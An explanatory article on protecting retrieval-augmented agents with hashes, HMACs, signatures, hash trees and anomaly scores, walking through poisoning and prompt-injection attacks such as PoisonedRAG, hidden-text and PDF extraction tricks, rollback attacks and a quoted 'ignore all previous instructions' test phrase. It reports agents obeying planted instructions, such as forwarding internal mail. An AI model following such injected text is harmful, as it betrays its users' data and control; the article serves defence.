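# Verifying and Scoring Retrieved Documents: Checksums, Signatures and Anomaly Thresholds for Retrieval-Augmented Agents

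## How retrieval-augmented agents read documents and how attackers poison them

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents fetched for it, as well as what the model learned in training. Google Search uses RAG for its AI Overviews, and many companies use it to run assistants over their own files. A retrieval-augmented agent fetches documents, web pages or its own stored notes while it works, and takes actions based on what it finds. Anyone who can plant or alter that text may be able to steer the result without touching the model or the user's question. There are two kinds of check on a document before the model reads it. Verification uses checksums and digital signatures to establish whether the document is the one it is supposed to be, and anomaly scoring estimates how much it looks like an attack.

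### From file to prompt

Suppose a company wants its assistant to answer questions about a supplier's safety manual. A crawler fetches the file, or an employee uploads it. A converter turns it into plain text, and another program cuts the text into chunks, which are passages short enough to store and retrieve one by one. An embedding model then computes an embedding vector for each chunk, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system stores each chunk's text and vector together. All the documents it can retrieve from make up its corpus.

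All of this happens before anyone asks a question. When a question arrives, the system computes an embedding vector for it too and finds the stored vectors most similar to it. The usual measure is the dot product (multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results) or the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which ignores their length. The system puts the few chunks with the highest similarity, often five, in the prompt with the question, and the model uses that prompt to write its answer.

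A chunk reaches the prompt because its vector is close to the question's, and nothing in this ranking measures whether the chunk is true. According to *TRIS* (2026), the system then trusts the evidence by default.

Attackers have more ways to reach an agent because much of what it reads never passes through a prepared corpus. It opens live web pages, emails and the output of other programs in the middle of a task. It may also keep notes and retrieve them later. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists several attacks that plant records in this memory, where a single record can affect plans and actions in later sessions. An agent that is misled can also take harmful actions, as well as write something false. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives an example in its September 2026 system card (a public report on a model's tests)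 for Claude Fable 5.1. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages. When the user asks the agent to summarize the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text and, if the attack works, forwards the messages.

### Kinds of attack and attacker

The simplest attack is to insert a false document. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) describes an attacker who publishes a page that repeats the terms of a scientific question and adds misleading text. The page can push genuine evidence out of the top few results before the model reads anything. Other attackers alter an existing document, such as by changing one dosage in a manual or one sentence in an encyclopedia article, so that the false statement gains credibility from the true text around it.

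In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a document, as in the email example. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey, classes this separately from corpus poisoning, which works through misleading evidence. The difference matters for detection because an instruction has a recognizable form, while a false statement may look like any other statement. An attacker can also change the stored vectors without altering any text, so that a chunk is retrieved for unrelated questions.

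An attacker's access determines which of these attacks are possible. An outsider who can only publish through public routes, such as a website, wiki edit, email or shared file, can plant false documents and hidden instructions but cannot change the stored vectors. Someone who can write to the store, for example through a database left open to the network, can change chunks and vectors after the system has checked the incoming files. An insider, who holds valid credentials or signing keys or has taken over the account of someone who does, can submit poisoned documents with all the required approvals.

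### PoisonedRAG

The founding case is *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, February 2024), which considers an attacker who picks a question and a false answer to it, such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and "Tim Cook". The attacker cannot read the corpus or query the model, but can get a few texts into the corpus. Each text must rank among the top results for the question and, once in the prompt, lead the model to the false answer. These two conditions can conflict. For example, a bare copy of the question ranks very well but contains no answer.

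Zou and colleagues built each poisoned document from two parts. One part carries the false answer. They asked GPT-4 to write about 30 words that would make a model reply "Tim Cook", tested the passage on a model, and asked for a new one if it failed. On average, one to three requests were enough. The other part gets the document retrieved. For this, they put the question, word for word, in front of the passage. An attacker who has the retriever's parameters can instead adjust the wording automatically to raise the similarity score, though this often made little difference in these tests.

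They planted five such texts for each of 100 questions in the corpus of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages used with the Natural Questions question set. With Google's PaLM 2, the attack success rate (the share of targeted questions on which the system gave the attacker's answer) was 97% on this set and 99% and 91% on two others. When the attacker knew nothing about the retriever, the rate was at least 88% for all eight models tested on every set.

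The set-up explains much of this. The system retrieved five chunks per question, the attacker had planted five, and on Natural Questions 96% of what the system retrieved was poison. The model hardly saw a genuine passage. When Zou and colleagues planted the question alone, success fell to 3%, and with the false passage alone it was 69%. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, the false passage alone succeeded every time, so the copied question is not always necessary. (It also makes these documents unusually easy to spot, which flatters detectors tested on them.)

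Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) later ran the same attack on Natural Questions in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* and measured a lower success rate of 62%. Retrieval does not explain the drop, because the planted texts ranked as high as in the original test. Different grading may explain part of it. Zou and colleagues counted a success whenever the false answer appeared anywhere in the reply, while Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge the replies. When Zhang and colleagues added many more texts with the correct answer to the corpus, success fell to 11% with a medium addition and 3% with a large one, mostly because genuine texts crowded out the planted ones. Well-documented subjects are therefore somewhat better protected than obscure ones.

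Attackers also need fewer documents than in 2024. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents CorruptRAG, which plants only one text per question. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, one version of it reached 88% on Natural Questions and 20% on the largest expansion, where PoisonedRAG reached 3%. *DenialRAG* (2026) also uses a single short document, which names the correct answer and explains why the reader should reject it in favour of the false one. How well this works depends on the model, what it already knows and the wording of the prompt.

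### How current models respond

PaLM 2 and GPT-4 are outdated, and as of autumn 2026 the best models resist most known injected instructions. Anthropic's September system card gives results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases. The success rate was 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% against most others.

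Those attacks were fixed in advance, but an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and shapes documents to pass it, does far better. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. It succeeded in 91% of attempts against Claude Opus 5 and 57% against Fable 5.1. When Anthropic switched on detectors that inspect fetched content before the model acts on it, a form of anomaly scoring already in commercial use, the rates fell to 18% and 13%. Anthropic considers this test harsher than real conditions because the attacker practised on the same scenarios used in the test. With the detectors on, at least one attempt still succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Without them, every success against Fable 5.1 came through Claude Opus 4.8, an older model to which Anthropic's safety filters redirect some requests.

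Other results from the second half of 2026 vary so widely that no single figure can stand for "current models". *INFUSE* (2026) reports an average success rate of 19.6% across 19 models, several of them old, with 41.9% for the worst. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) found full success in 5.6% of 14,560 runs of an agent from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. At the other extreme, *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) put models of the GPT-6 family in control of robot arms, and they acted on instructions planted in emails, vendor updates and driver output in 82% to 91% of cases. (Those percentages are nine and ten elevenths, which suggests a small test.)

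Results vary partly because tests use different attacks, numbers of attempts and safeguards. Developers' own reports are no easier to compare. VentureBeat pointed out in June 2026, in *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors to outside services.

Most of these tests use instructions that have little to do with the user's task. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compares such instructions with injected text that pushes the model towards a wrong result close to what the user asked for. The figures below are attack success rates within three attempts on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated agent tasks.

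| Model | Unrelated instruction | Wrong result close to the task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 16.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.4% | 27.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% |

All six models did worse on text that stayed close to the task, GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of 14. A PoisonedRAG-style document resembles an unrelated instruction even less, because it contains no command for the model to refuse. Low attack success rates for injected instructions are therefore weak evidence that a model will resist false facts.

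### Two questions about a document

If the model cannot be relied on to reject bad text, the system has to examine the text beforehand. Verification checks whether a document is the one it should be. It requires some record of what the document ought to be, and the result is yes or no. Anomaly scoring needs no such record because it checks whether the document looks like an attack. It produces an anomaly score, a number for how unlike normal documents, or how like an attack, a document is. Someone must then choose a threshold, the score at or above which the system flags a document.

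In an example set of ten documents, five are harmless, with scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70, and five are poisoned, with scores of 0.40, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless documents that the system flags. The miss rate, which papers often call the false-negative rate, is the share of poisoned documents that it fails to flag.

| Threshold | Harmless documents flagged | False-positive rate | Poisoned documents missed | Miss rate |
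|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 2 of 5 | 40% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 0.55 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.75 | 0 of 5 | 0% | 2 of 5 | 40% |

Each row is a possible operating point, the pair of error rates a system has at the threshold it uses. Moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other.

Papers often summarize a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on any one threshold. It is the chance that a random poisoned document scores higher than a random harmless one. The ten documents form 25 pairs of one poisoned and one harmless document. The poisoned document at 0.40 outscores three of the harmless ones, the one at 0.60 outscores four, and each of the other three outscores all five. The poisoned document therefore scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.88. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect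 ranking would give 1. The AUROC and the two error rates do not depend on prevalence, the share of documents that are poisoned before any filtering. Prevalence is 50% in this example, far higher than is likely in a working corpus.

Researchers have put much more effort into poisoning documents than into protecting them before retrieval. Xu and colleagues classified 64 papers on attacks and 56 on defences. Of these, 42 describe attacks that begin before retrieval, and only four describe defences that begin there. Two of these four, *RAG-Forensics* and *Who Taught the Lie?*, trace a bad answer back to the passage responsible, so they help only after the harm is done. The other two, *D-RAG* and *Proof-Carrying Answers*, work with provenance, the record of where a document came from and what has happened to it since.

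The count is limited because it stops at April 2026 and experts hand-picked nearly all of the survey's papers from 552 eligible ones. The search also required a term for RAG in the title or abstract, which excludes the much older general literature on checksums and signatures. Verification tools therefore exist, and the gap is in adapting them to retrieval. Xu and colleagues see a particular need for this because newer poisoned documents read fluently and resemble the rest of the corpus, which weakens defences that look for anomalies.

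## What a checksum proves and what a signature adds

Calling a document verified can mean that it is unchanged since an earlier moment, that it comes from the source it names, that it is the current version, or that its content is true. Hashes and signatures can establish the first two, and signed version numbers and dates help show that the document is current. No calculation on a document's bytes can establish that its content is true, because anyone can hash and sign a false statement.

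Suppose a company's refund policy lets its AI agent approve refunds of up to $250. An attacker gains write access to the document store and changes the figure to $520. The sentence still reads normally, and the agent starts approving larger refunds.

### From checksums to signatures

A checksum is a short value computed from a file to reveal changes. Computers store every character as a number, with the digits 0 to 9 as 48 to 57, and a very simple checksum adds these numbers. For "250" the sum is 50 + 53 + 48 = 151. If a disk error turned the 5 into a 6, the sum would be 152, revealing the damage. The attacker's "520" has the same digits in another order, so its sum is also 151.

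Checksums such as CRC-32, which ZIP files use, would catch this swap. But CRC-32 follows a simple public formula, so a forger can calculate four extra bytes that give the altered file the same checksum as the original. A match therefore makes accidental damage unlikely but doesn't rule out deliberate tampering.

A cryptographic hash is a checksum for which no one can feasibly find a second file with the same value. The usual choice, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into 256 bits. Changing one character flips about half of them in a pattern that no one knows how to steer. To match the hash of the $250 policy, a forger would have to try about 2²⁵⁶ altered texts. An attacker who writes both versions, a harmless one for approval and a harmful one to swap in later, needs only about 2¹²⁸ tries, which is still far out of reach. (The older functions MD5 and SHA-1 no longer qualify, because researchers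 have produced pairs of different files with the same value.)

In the example, the system records the policy's hash at ingestion. When the agent retrieves the policy, the system hashes the text again, finds a different value and withholds the chunk. The store returns chunks rather than whole files, so ingestion must also record a hash for each chunk. If the copy of the recorded hash is genuine, a match proves that the bytes are the same ones the system hashed earlier. It does not show who wrote them. A mismatch does not prove an attack, because legitimate reformatting also changes the hash.

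This protection fails if the recorded hash is in the same database as the text. Computing a SHA-256 hash requires no secret, so the attacker can write $520, compute the new hash and overwrite the old one. The next check then passes. The company can prevent this by keeping the hashes on a separate system that the attacker cannot write to, or by protecting them with a secret.

A keyed hash, usually HMAC (hash-based message authentication code), uses a secret. It mixes a key K into the calculation for a message m:

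HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))

Here H is the hash function, ‖ joins two strings, ⊕ is bitwise XOR, and ipad and opad are fixed constants that turn K into two different keys. The second round of hashing is needed because, with a single round of SHA-256 over the key and the message, an attacker who had seen one valid value could add text to the end of the message and compute the new value without the key.

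An attacker who writes $520 cannot compute the matching HMAC unless they steal the key. A match proves to a key holder that they or another holder produced the value. But everyone who can check an HMAC can also create one. If the retrieval server holds the key, whoever takes over the server can create a valid HMAC for any text, and an auditor could not tell which key holder was responsible.

Zhou, Feng and Yang (2025), in *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, apply HMAC to the shared part of a corpus. An administrator stores each public entry as an address, an embedding vector, the text and an HMAC computed from the vector and text with a system-wide key. During user initialization, the system recomputes the HMACs, and if one does not match, it treats the entry as tampered with and rolls back. This would catch the change to $520. But the HMAC covers neither the address nor a version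 number, so an attacker could move a valid entry to another address, or restore an outdated policy with its old HMAC, and pass the check. The scheme also assumes that the keys stay safe inside trusted hardware.

Zhou and colleagues report a 0% success rate for eight poisoning attacks, including PoisonedRAG, on four datasets. Their table also gives a recall of zero. They define recall as the share of poisoned documents that the defence detects, so taken literally, the defence detected none. They instead take the zeros as a sign that the system never retrieved any planted text. Either way, the result does not show what would happen if an administrator unknowingly ingested a poisoned document and gave it a valid HMAC.

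A digital signature lets others check a document's approval without giving them the power to approve documents themselves. The signer has a private key and publishes a matching public key. To sign the policy, the head of customer service computes a signature from the document and the private key, on a machine not connected to the store. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches these exact bytes. In practice, the signer often signs a short record, called an attestation, containing the document's hash, source, time and signer.

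The retrieval server now needs only the public key. An attacker who controls the store can replace the text, the hash and the signature, but a signature made with the attacker's own key fails against the company's public key. To get $520 accepted, the attacker would have to steal the private key, trick the signer into approving the change, or replace the public key on the retrieval server. A valid signature proves to anyone with the genuine public key that someone with the private key approved these exact bytes, though that person could be mistaken or a malicious insider.

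The remaining way to attack a signature is to break the mathematics behind it, which matters most for records that must stay valid for years. A large enough quantum computer could work out private keys for the elliptic-curve signatures in common use, including those that use the P-256 curve. In May 2025, security agencies from the US, UK, Australia and New Zealand recommended quantum-resistant signatures in joint guidance (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025). The move has since become more urgent. On December 3, 2026, a day after the US National Security Agency issued an advisory, Google and Mozilla announced that they would migrate away from P-256. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026), a post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, links these warnings to unpublished results at OpenAI and Anthropic.

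Researchers are testing the replacements with AI too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a quantum-resistant signature scheme that no production system depends on. In November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on ML-DSA, one of the standards the agencies recommend, but the attack would need many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) reports that a group of cryptographers who reviewed the attack found no practical break and advised continuing the transition. Each attestation in a corpus should therefore name its signature algorithm, so that the company that maintains the corpus can find old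 records and sign them again.

### Checking a large corpus with a hash tree

If a company signs every document separately, an attacker could delete the refund policy and every remaining signature would still be valid. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, covers the whole collection with one signature.

Suppose the corpus holds four documents: the refund policy D1, a price list D2, a warranty D3 and a privacy notice D4. The system hashes each of them to get h1, h2, h3 and h4. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes the results:

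- h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2)
- h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4)
- root = H(h12 ‖ h34)

The company signs only the root. If the attacker changes the figure in D1, then h1, h12 and the root all change. Deleting a document, adding one or swapping two also changes the root.

The system can check D1 at retrieval without reading the other three documents. It needs the signed root, h2 and h34. It hashes the retrieved text to get h1, joins this with h2 to compute h12, joins that with h34 to compute the root, and compares the result with the signed one. The store can supply h2 and h34 even if an attacker controls it. To make false values produce the signed root, the attacker would have to find two different inputs with the same hash, which is not feasible.

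The number of supplied hashes grows by one each time the corpus doubles. The 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages in the PoisonedRAG tests would require at most 22 hashes, or 704 bytes. The tree also helps an auditor find a change quickly. If two copies of the four-document corpus have different roots, the auditor compares their values for h12 and h34, follows the one that differs, and reaches the altered document without comparing everything else.

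### Old versions with valid signatures

Suppose the company lowers its refund limit from $250 to $100 and signs the new policy. The attacker has kept the old policy and its signature, and puts both back. Hash and signature checks accept the old document because it is unchanged and comes from the named source. This is called a rollback attack, and it also works with an old hash tree and its signed root.

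The first defence is a version number inside the signed record. The system stores the highest version it has accepted and rejects anything lower. But an attacker who blocks all updates can keep a system on the old version forever, because this check can't detect a newer version that never arrives. An expiry date limits this attack, since the system must fetch a new record or stop using the document once the signed record expires. This works only if the system's clock is right.

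The Update Framework (TUF), a design for distributing software updates safely, uses both and splits the signing among four roles. The root role lists the keys that the other roles may use. The targets role signs the hashes of the files. The snapshot role signs a list of current version numbers, so that an attacker cannot combine old records with new ones. The timestamp role signs a short-lived statement of which snapshot is the latest. The company can keep the root and targets keys offline, and only the timestamp key must stay in constant use. Someone who steals the timestamp key can hold back updates for a while but cannot sign a new refund policy.

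Version numbers do not help if someone with the signing key gives different readers different documents under the same number. A transparency log, which is a public list in the form of a hash tree, makes this visible. Its operator must prove that each new root extends the previous one without altering earlier entries. If systems accept only documents in the log, the company can detect a refund policy it never issued. Someone has to monitor the log for this, because the log does not block such a policy by itself.

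Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, tested how much such additions matter for RAG. Their system ran offline on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer. New documents arrived in a "knowledge pack" of text, precomputed vectors and a signed list of SHA-256 hashes. They compared two ways of checking a pack. The basic check required matching hashes and a signature from any key in the device's store. The layered check accepted only the key named in the pack, and only if no one had revoked it. It also required that the pack be unexpired, have a higher version number than the installed pack and contain vectors from the right embedding model.

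| Pack offered to the device | Signature and hashes only | Layered checks |
|---|---|---|
| Older version | Accepted | Rejected |
| Installed version issued again | Accepted | Rejected |
| Expired pack | Accepted | Rejected |
| Pack for a different embedding model | Accepted | Rejected |
| Pack signed with a revoked key | Accepted | Rejected |
| Pack signed with a revoked key but naming the current one | Accepted | Rejected |
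| Pack signed with an unknown key | Rejected | Rejected |
| Altered passage | Rejected | Rejected |
| Index from a different build | Rejected | Rejected |

The basic check accepted six of the nine bad packs, and the layered one accepted none. The median time rose only from 4.53 milliseconds for the basic check to 4.55 for the layered one. Computing vectors for the 950 passages on the same device took almost 29 minutes.

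Feretzakis and Papaspyridis's first version of the layered check had an easily repeated mistake. It tested the signature against every key in the store but looked up revocation only for the key named in the pack. An attacker with a revoked key could therefore sign a pack with it, name the current key and pass both checks. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found the flaw during review, fixed it and reran all the tests. Other assumptions remain untested, such as that an attacker cannot reset the version number stored on the device, and that the device loads the same bytes it checked.

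A follow-up by the same two researchers, *Signed but Steerable* (2026), adds a transparency log and separate signing rights. One key is enough to add a chunk, but replacing or deleting an existing chunk takes signatures from several editors. In the refund example, an attacker with one stolen key could add a second, conflicting policy but could not replace the real one. The tests covered 19 updates, including 12 structural attacks, which target signatures, versions or permissions rather than what the text states. The layered checks rejected all 12.

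Of the 19 decisions, 17 were as expected. Both errors came from a separate language-based screen for contradictions, which quarantined a harmless addition and mishandled a poisoned one. These results show the rules work against the attacks they were written for. The researchers designed both the attacks and the checks and work for a company that sells software in this area, so a test by outsiders would be stronger evidence. In the earlier study, a poisoned pack with a valid current signature passed every pack check.

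### When to check

A system can verify documents when it ingests them, each time it retrieves them, or in scheduled audits of the whole corpus, and each of these checks misses problems that another would catch.

| Time of check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | Changes on the way in, unapproved signers, old versions | Every later change in the store |
| Retrieval | Changes to the chunks about to enter the prompt | Deleted documents, and genuine documents that the search failed to return |
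| Scheduled audit | Changed, missing or extra documents anywhere in the corpus | Changes that the attacker reverses before the next audit |

If the attacker changes the limit to $520 at nine in the morning and restores it at five, a nightly audit finds nothing wrong. A check at retrieval catches the change the first time the agent looks up the policy. But the attacker could instead delete the policy, so that the agent relies on an old customer email that mentions a higher limit. Every chunk the agent retrieves would then be genuine, and only an audit would show that the corpus no longer matches its signed root.

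Checking passages at retrieval takes little time. The Raspberry Pi verified a whole pack of 950 passages in about 4 milliseconds, and a typical question retrieves about five. The system must hash the same copy of the text that it puts in the prompt. If it checks one copy and then reads the store again, an attacker can change the text in between. Audits take longer because they read everything, but they can run when the system is idle.

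The joint guidance of May 2025 recommends checks at several of these points. It comes from agencies including the US National Security Agency, the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its counterparts in New Zealand and the UK. The guidance says organizations should verify a dataset before ingesting it and sign it at ingestion. Whoever revises the data should sign the revision, and the database should store it as a new entry and keep the old one where feasible. Before each training run, the developer should verify the database's certificate. If the check fails, the developer should abort the run and audit the whole database.

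Hashes matter especially for datasets that consist of links, because anyone who buys an expired domain on the list controls what later users download from it. The agencies estimate that an effective attack would cost roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some. They advise curators to publish a hash of each linked file and to download the files again periodically to check for changes. Users should check the hash when they download a file and discard any file that does not match.

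The guidance does not fully cover retrieval. Its advice on signatures refers to data used for training and fine-tuning. Applying it to a corpus that a model only reads is a reasonable extension, but the agencies don't spell it out. The guidance also recommends "checksums and cryptographic hashes" together for detecting tampering, although a simple checksum would not stop a forger. For pages crawled from the open web, it acknowledges that there is no original approved version to check a hash against. The same is true when an agent opens a page for the first time.

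All these checks assume that the company can inspect its own corpus. A customer of a hosted RAG service cannot inspect the provider's corpus, and the provider could skip the search and let the model answer from memory. *VeriRAG* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let the provider prove that it correctly ran the retrieval it claims, including the choice of the top results, without revealing the documents. For a 37-gigabyte dataset, producing a proof took 96 seconds and checking it took 3. An agent that searches many times per task could not wait that long for each result, so customers might ask for proofs of only a random sample of answers. A valid proof also doesn't rule out poisoned documents, because a correctly run search can return them if they are in the provider's dataset.

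## Web pages, PDFs and hidden text: when the verified file is not what the model reads

A hash covers the bytes of a file, but a language model usually reads text that an extractor program has pulled out of those bytes. A person who opens the file sees a third version, the page that Excel or a PDF viewer draws on the screen. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a budget spreadsheet that displays a total of $1,000. The cell stores 1,000,000, and a number format makes Excel show it in thousands. Six of the seven spreadsheet extractors Li tested ignore the format, so a model that relies on one of them reads a budget of 1,000,000. If a manager checks the spreadsheet on screen and signs it, the signature stays valid because the file's bytes haven't changed.

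Hash checks can also go wrong the other way, when the bytes change but the content doesn't.

### When two copies are the same document

A news page may show different advertisements on each visit, so every download has a different hash even if the article is the same. Opening a PDF and saving it again can also change its hash, because the software may write a new date or rearrange the file's internal parts. Plain text has this problem too, because Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, allows two spellings of "café". The é can be a single character, which takes two bytes, or an ordinary e followed by a separate accent, which takes three. The spellings look identical, but their hashes differ.

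A website can also recognize an AI agent from the way it requests a page, and send it different text from what people see. The agent's hash is then correct, but for a version of the page that people don't see. To detect this, the system has to fetch a second copy the way an ordinary browser would, compare the two, and work out which differences are only advertisements.

The usual solution is to hash a canonical form, the one agreed way of writing content as bytes, so that equal content gives equal hashes. For a web page, this might mean keeping the article and dropping the menus and advertisements. For text, Unicode defines several standard forms. NFC gives "café" the same bytes whether the é is stored as one character or as an e plus an accent. NFKC is stronger and also replaces special characters with plainer equivalents.

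Deciding how much to normalize is difficult. For example, the dose "10³ µg" means 1,000 micrograms. Unicode has two characters that look like µ, the micro sign and the Greek letter mu, and a converter may swap one for the other. The table compares two later copies with an original that uses the micro sign.

| Later copy | Raw bytes | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ μg, with the Greek letter (honest) | Hash differs | Hash differs | Hash matches |
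| 103 µg (altered dose) | Hash differs | Hash differs | Hash matches |

NFC normalization changes too little, so the check rejects the legitimate copy. With NFKC the check accepts that copy, but NFKC also turns the raised 3 in 10³ into an ordinary 3, so an attacker could change 10³ to 103, cutting the dose to about a tenth, and still pass. If the system gives the model the NFKC text, the model reads 103 even without an attacker.

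Other common clean-up steps carry similar risks. Removing punctuation makes "1.5" and "15" equal, and a program that strips advertisements from a page may also remove a boxed safety warning. For most corpora, normalizing lightly and having a person review the failures is safer. The attestation should name the exact rules, because a later version of the same software may normalize differently.

### How much honest web content fails a hash check

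In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how much content a strict check would reject. They studied image datasets that publish only web addresses and captions, because sharing the images would raise cost, privacy and copyright problems. An attacker can poison these datasets by buying expired domains that they link to, a risk the May 2025 guidance also warns of. In August 2022, an attacker with $1,000 could have bought control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets.

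Carlini and colleagues proposed the defence that the guidance also recommends, a published hash for each linked file. Six of the ten datasets now publish such hashes. But a hash check also rejects files that have changed for harmless reasons. The researchers had a 2018 copy of one dataset with 3.3 million images, and in 2023 they downloaded the same addresses again. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million of them matched. A hash check would have rejected the other 1.8 million, or 62% of the images still online. Nearly all of these would probably have been false alarms, because websites resize, crop and re-encode images for ordinary reasons, and the researchers knew of no real poisoning of such datasets.

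A perceptual hash, which gives similar images the same value, would accept more legitimate copies, but attackers can design images to fool it. Comparing the meaning of two versions of a text is no safer. In *RAGShield*, which proposes a defence for government RAG systems, Patil (2026) changed one number in each of 20 passages. The embedding vectors before and after had an average similarity of 0.9964, where 1 means identical.

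The 62% figure describes images over five years, so it does not predict how many text pages would fail in a retrieval system. But the same weakness affects any system that approves a web address and fetches the content later. A company running RAG can often keep its own copy of the approved page. If the live page stops matching that copy, the company can review the new version while still using the old one. It loses only freshness, which matters little for a safety manual but a lot for a page of current prices. However, attackers need much less to succeed against RAG, because one page can be enough to change an answer, and a single expired domain may give them that page.

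Keeping a copy also preserves whatever was on the page at that moment. Wikipedia publishes periodic snapshots of its articles, and Carlini and colleagues found that they could predict when each article would be copied. A vandal could edit an article just beforehand, and the false text would stay in the snapshot after editors had corrected the live page. A hash taken at the time of the snapshot would match the vandalized version. The researchers estimated that this kind of attack could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia.

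By one estimate, editors undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. A crawler that held new versions for a day and applied any corrections made in that time would therefore let in about a fifth as many bad edits as one that waited five minutes.

### Text that people cannot see

An attacker who can supply a file does not need to change it later. In *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*, Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues (2025) built PhantomText, a toolkit that alters Word, HTML and PDF files in 19 ways that a reader is unlikely to notice. According to the *PhantomText Toolkit* page, these include transparent text, text of zero size and text placed outside the page. The researchers tested the attacks on five data loaders, the programs that turn files into text for RAG, and succeeded in 74.4% of 357 scenarios. This figure does not show how often the final answer changed,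 because a loader is only the first step in RAG, though Patil describes the five as RAG frameworks. In separate tests, the attacks also worked on complete RAG systems, including Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI Assistants.

Web pages can also contain hidden text. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) points out that HTML comments, which browsers don't display, can remain in the raw text an agent reads.

The first version of RAGShield has a simple measure of hidden content. It removes invisible characters, hidden layers and invisible parts of web pages, and compares the document's length before and after:

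δ = 1 − (length after removal ÷ length before removal)

RAGShield flags a document if δ is over 5% and blocks it if δ is over 20%. The false passages in PoisonedRAG were about 30 words long, or roughly 180 characters. If an attacker hides one in a notice of 500 characters, δ is 180 ÷ 680, or 26%, and RAGShield blocks the notice. In a manual of 5,000 characters, the same passage gives a δ of 3.5% and passes. δ depends on how much of the text is hidden, not on what the hidden text could do, so an attacker can lower it by adding harmless visible text.

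Legitimate files contain hidden text too. Li examined 2,229 real Office files and found hidden text in 7% of the Word documents and speaker notes in 71% of the presentations. A filter that treats speaker notes as hidden text could therefore flag many ordinary presentations.

There is little evidence so far that the RAGShield measure works. Patil's program removes only zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen, and the test included just eight documents with hidden text. The design also computes the hash after removing hidden content, so an attacker could add a short hidden passage to a signed document without changing its hash. This is harmless if the model receives the cleaned text, but if the loader returns to the original file, the model reads the hidden passage even though the signature is still valid.

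*PhantomLint* (2025) presents a detector for hidden instructions in PDFs and web pages. The detector found them in all 26 test documents, but its developers made those documents themselves, with obvious commands such as "ignore all previous instructions".

### Visible text that the model reads differently

Removing hidden text does not stop attacks that hide none. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, found 25 ways to make a PDF's extracted text differ from its visible page, several of them without hidden text. A PDF stores each character as a code, which the viewer draws using a shape from the font. Extractors use a separate table to convert the code to a letter. If an attacker changes the table, the page can show an R while the extractor returns an A. An attacker can also use an accessibility feature that attaches replacement text to part of a page, so that the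 page shows "SAFE" while some extractors return "FRAUD". Storing the pieces of a two-column page in the wrong order can also scramble the extracted text.

Whether a method works depends on the extractor. Of the 25 methods, 22 worked on PDFium, an open-source PDF library, and nine on Adobe Acrobat. Because programs can extract different text from the same PDF, a signature on "the text" means little unless it includes the name of the program that extracted it.

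In March 2026, Liu and Ming tested seven commercial AI services on files that each contained a trick meant to produce a false answer. The number of methods that worked at least once in ten attempts ranged from 12 for Gemini 3 to 21 for GPT-5.4. When they removed the trick from each file and changed nothing else, none of 1,260 runs gave the false answer.

Li found the same problem in Office files in October 2026. Five attacks on eight products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, succeeded in 64% of 400 trials. The spreadsheet attack worked 88% of the time. Success rates were 80% against the Claude chat assistant and 24% against Claude Code, which unpacks the file and inspects its parts. A stronger model does not solve the problem if it receives the wrong text. In a separate test, Li gave three current models the extracted text, and they repeated the false reading every time. Claude Opus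 5.5 checked the inflated total against the individual items, but the extractor had inflated those too, so the sum was correct.

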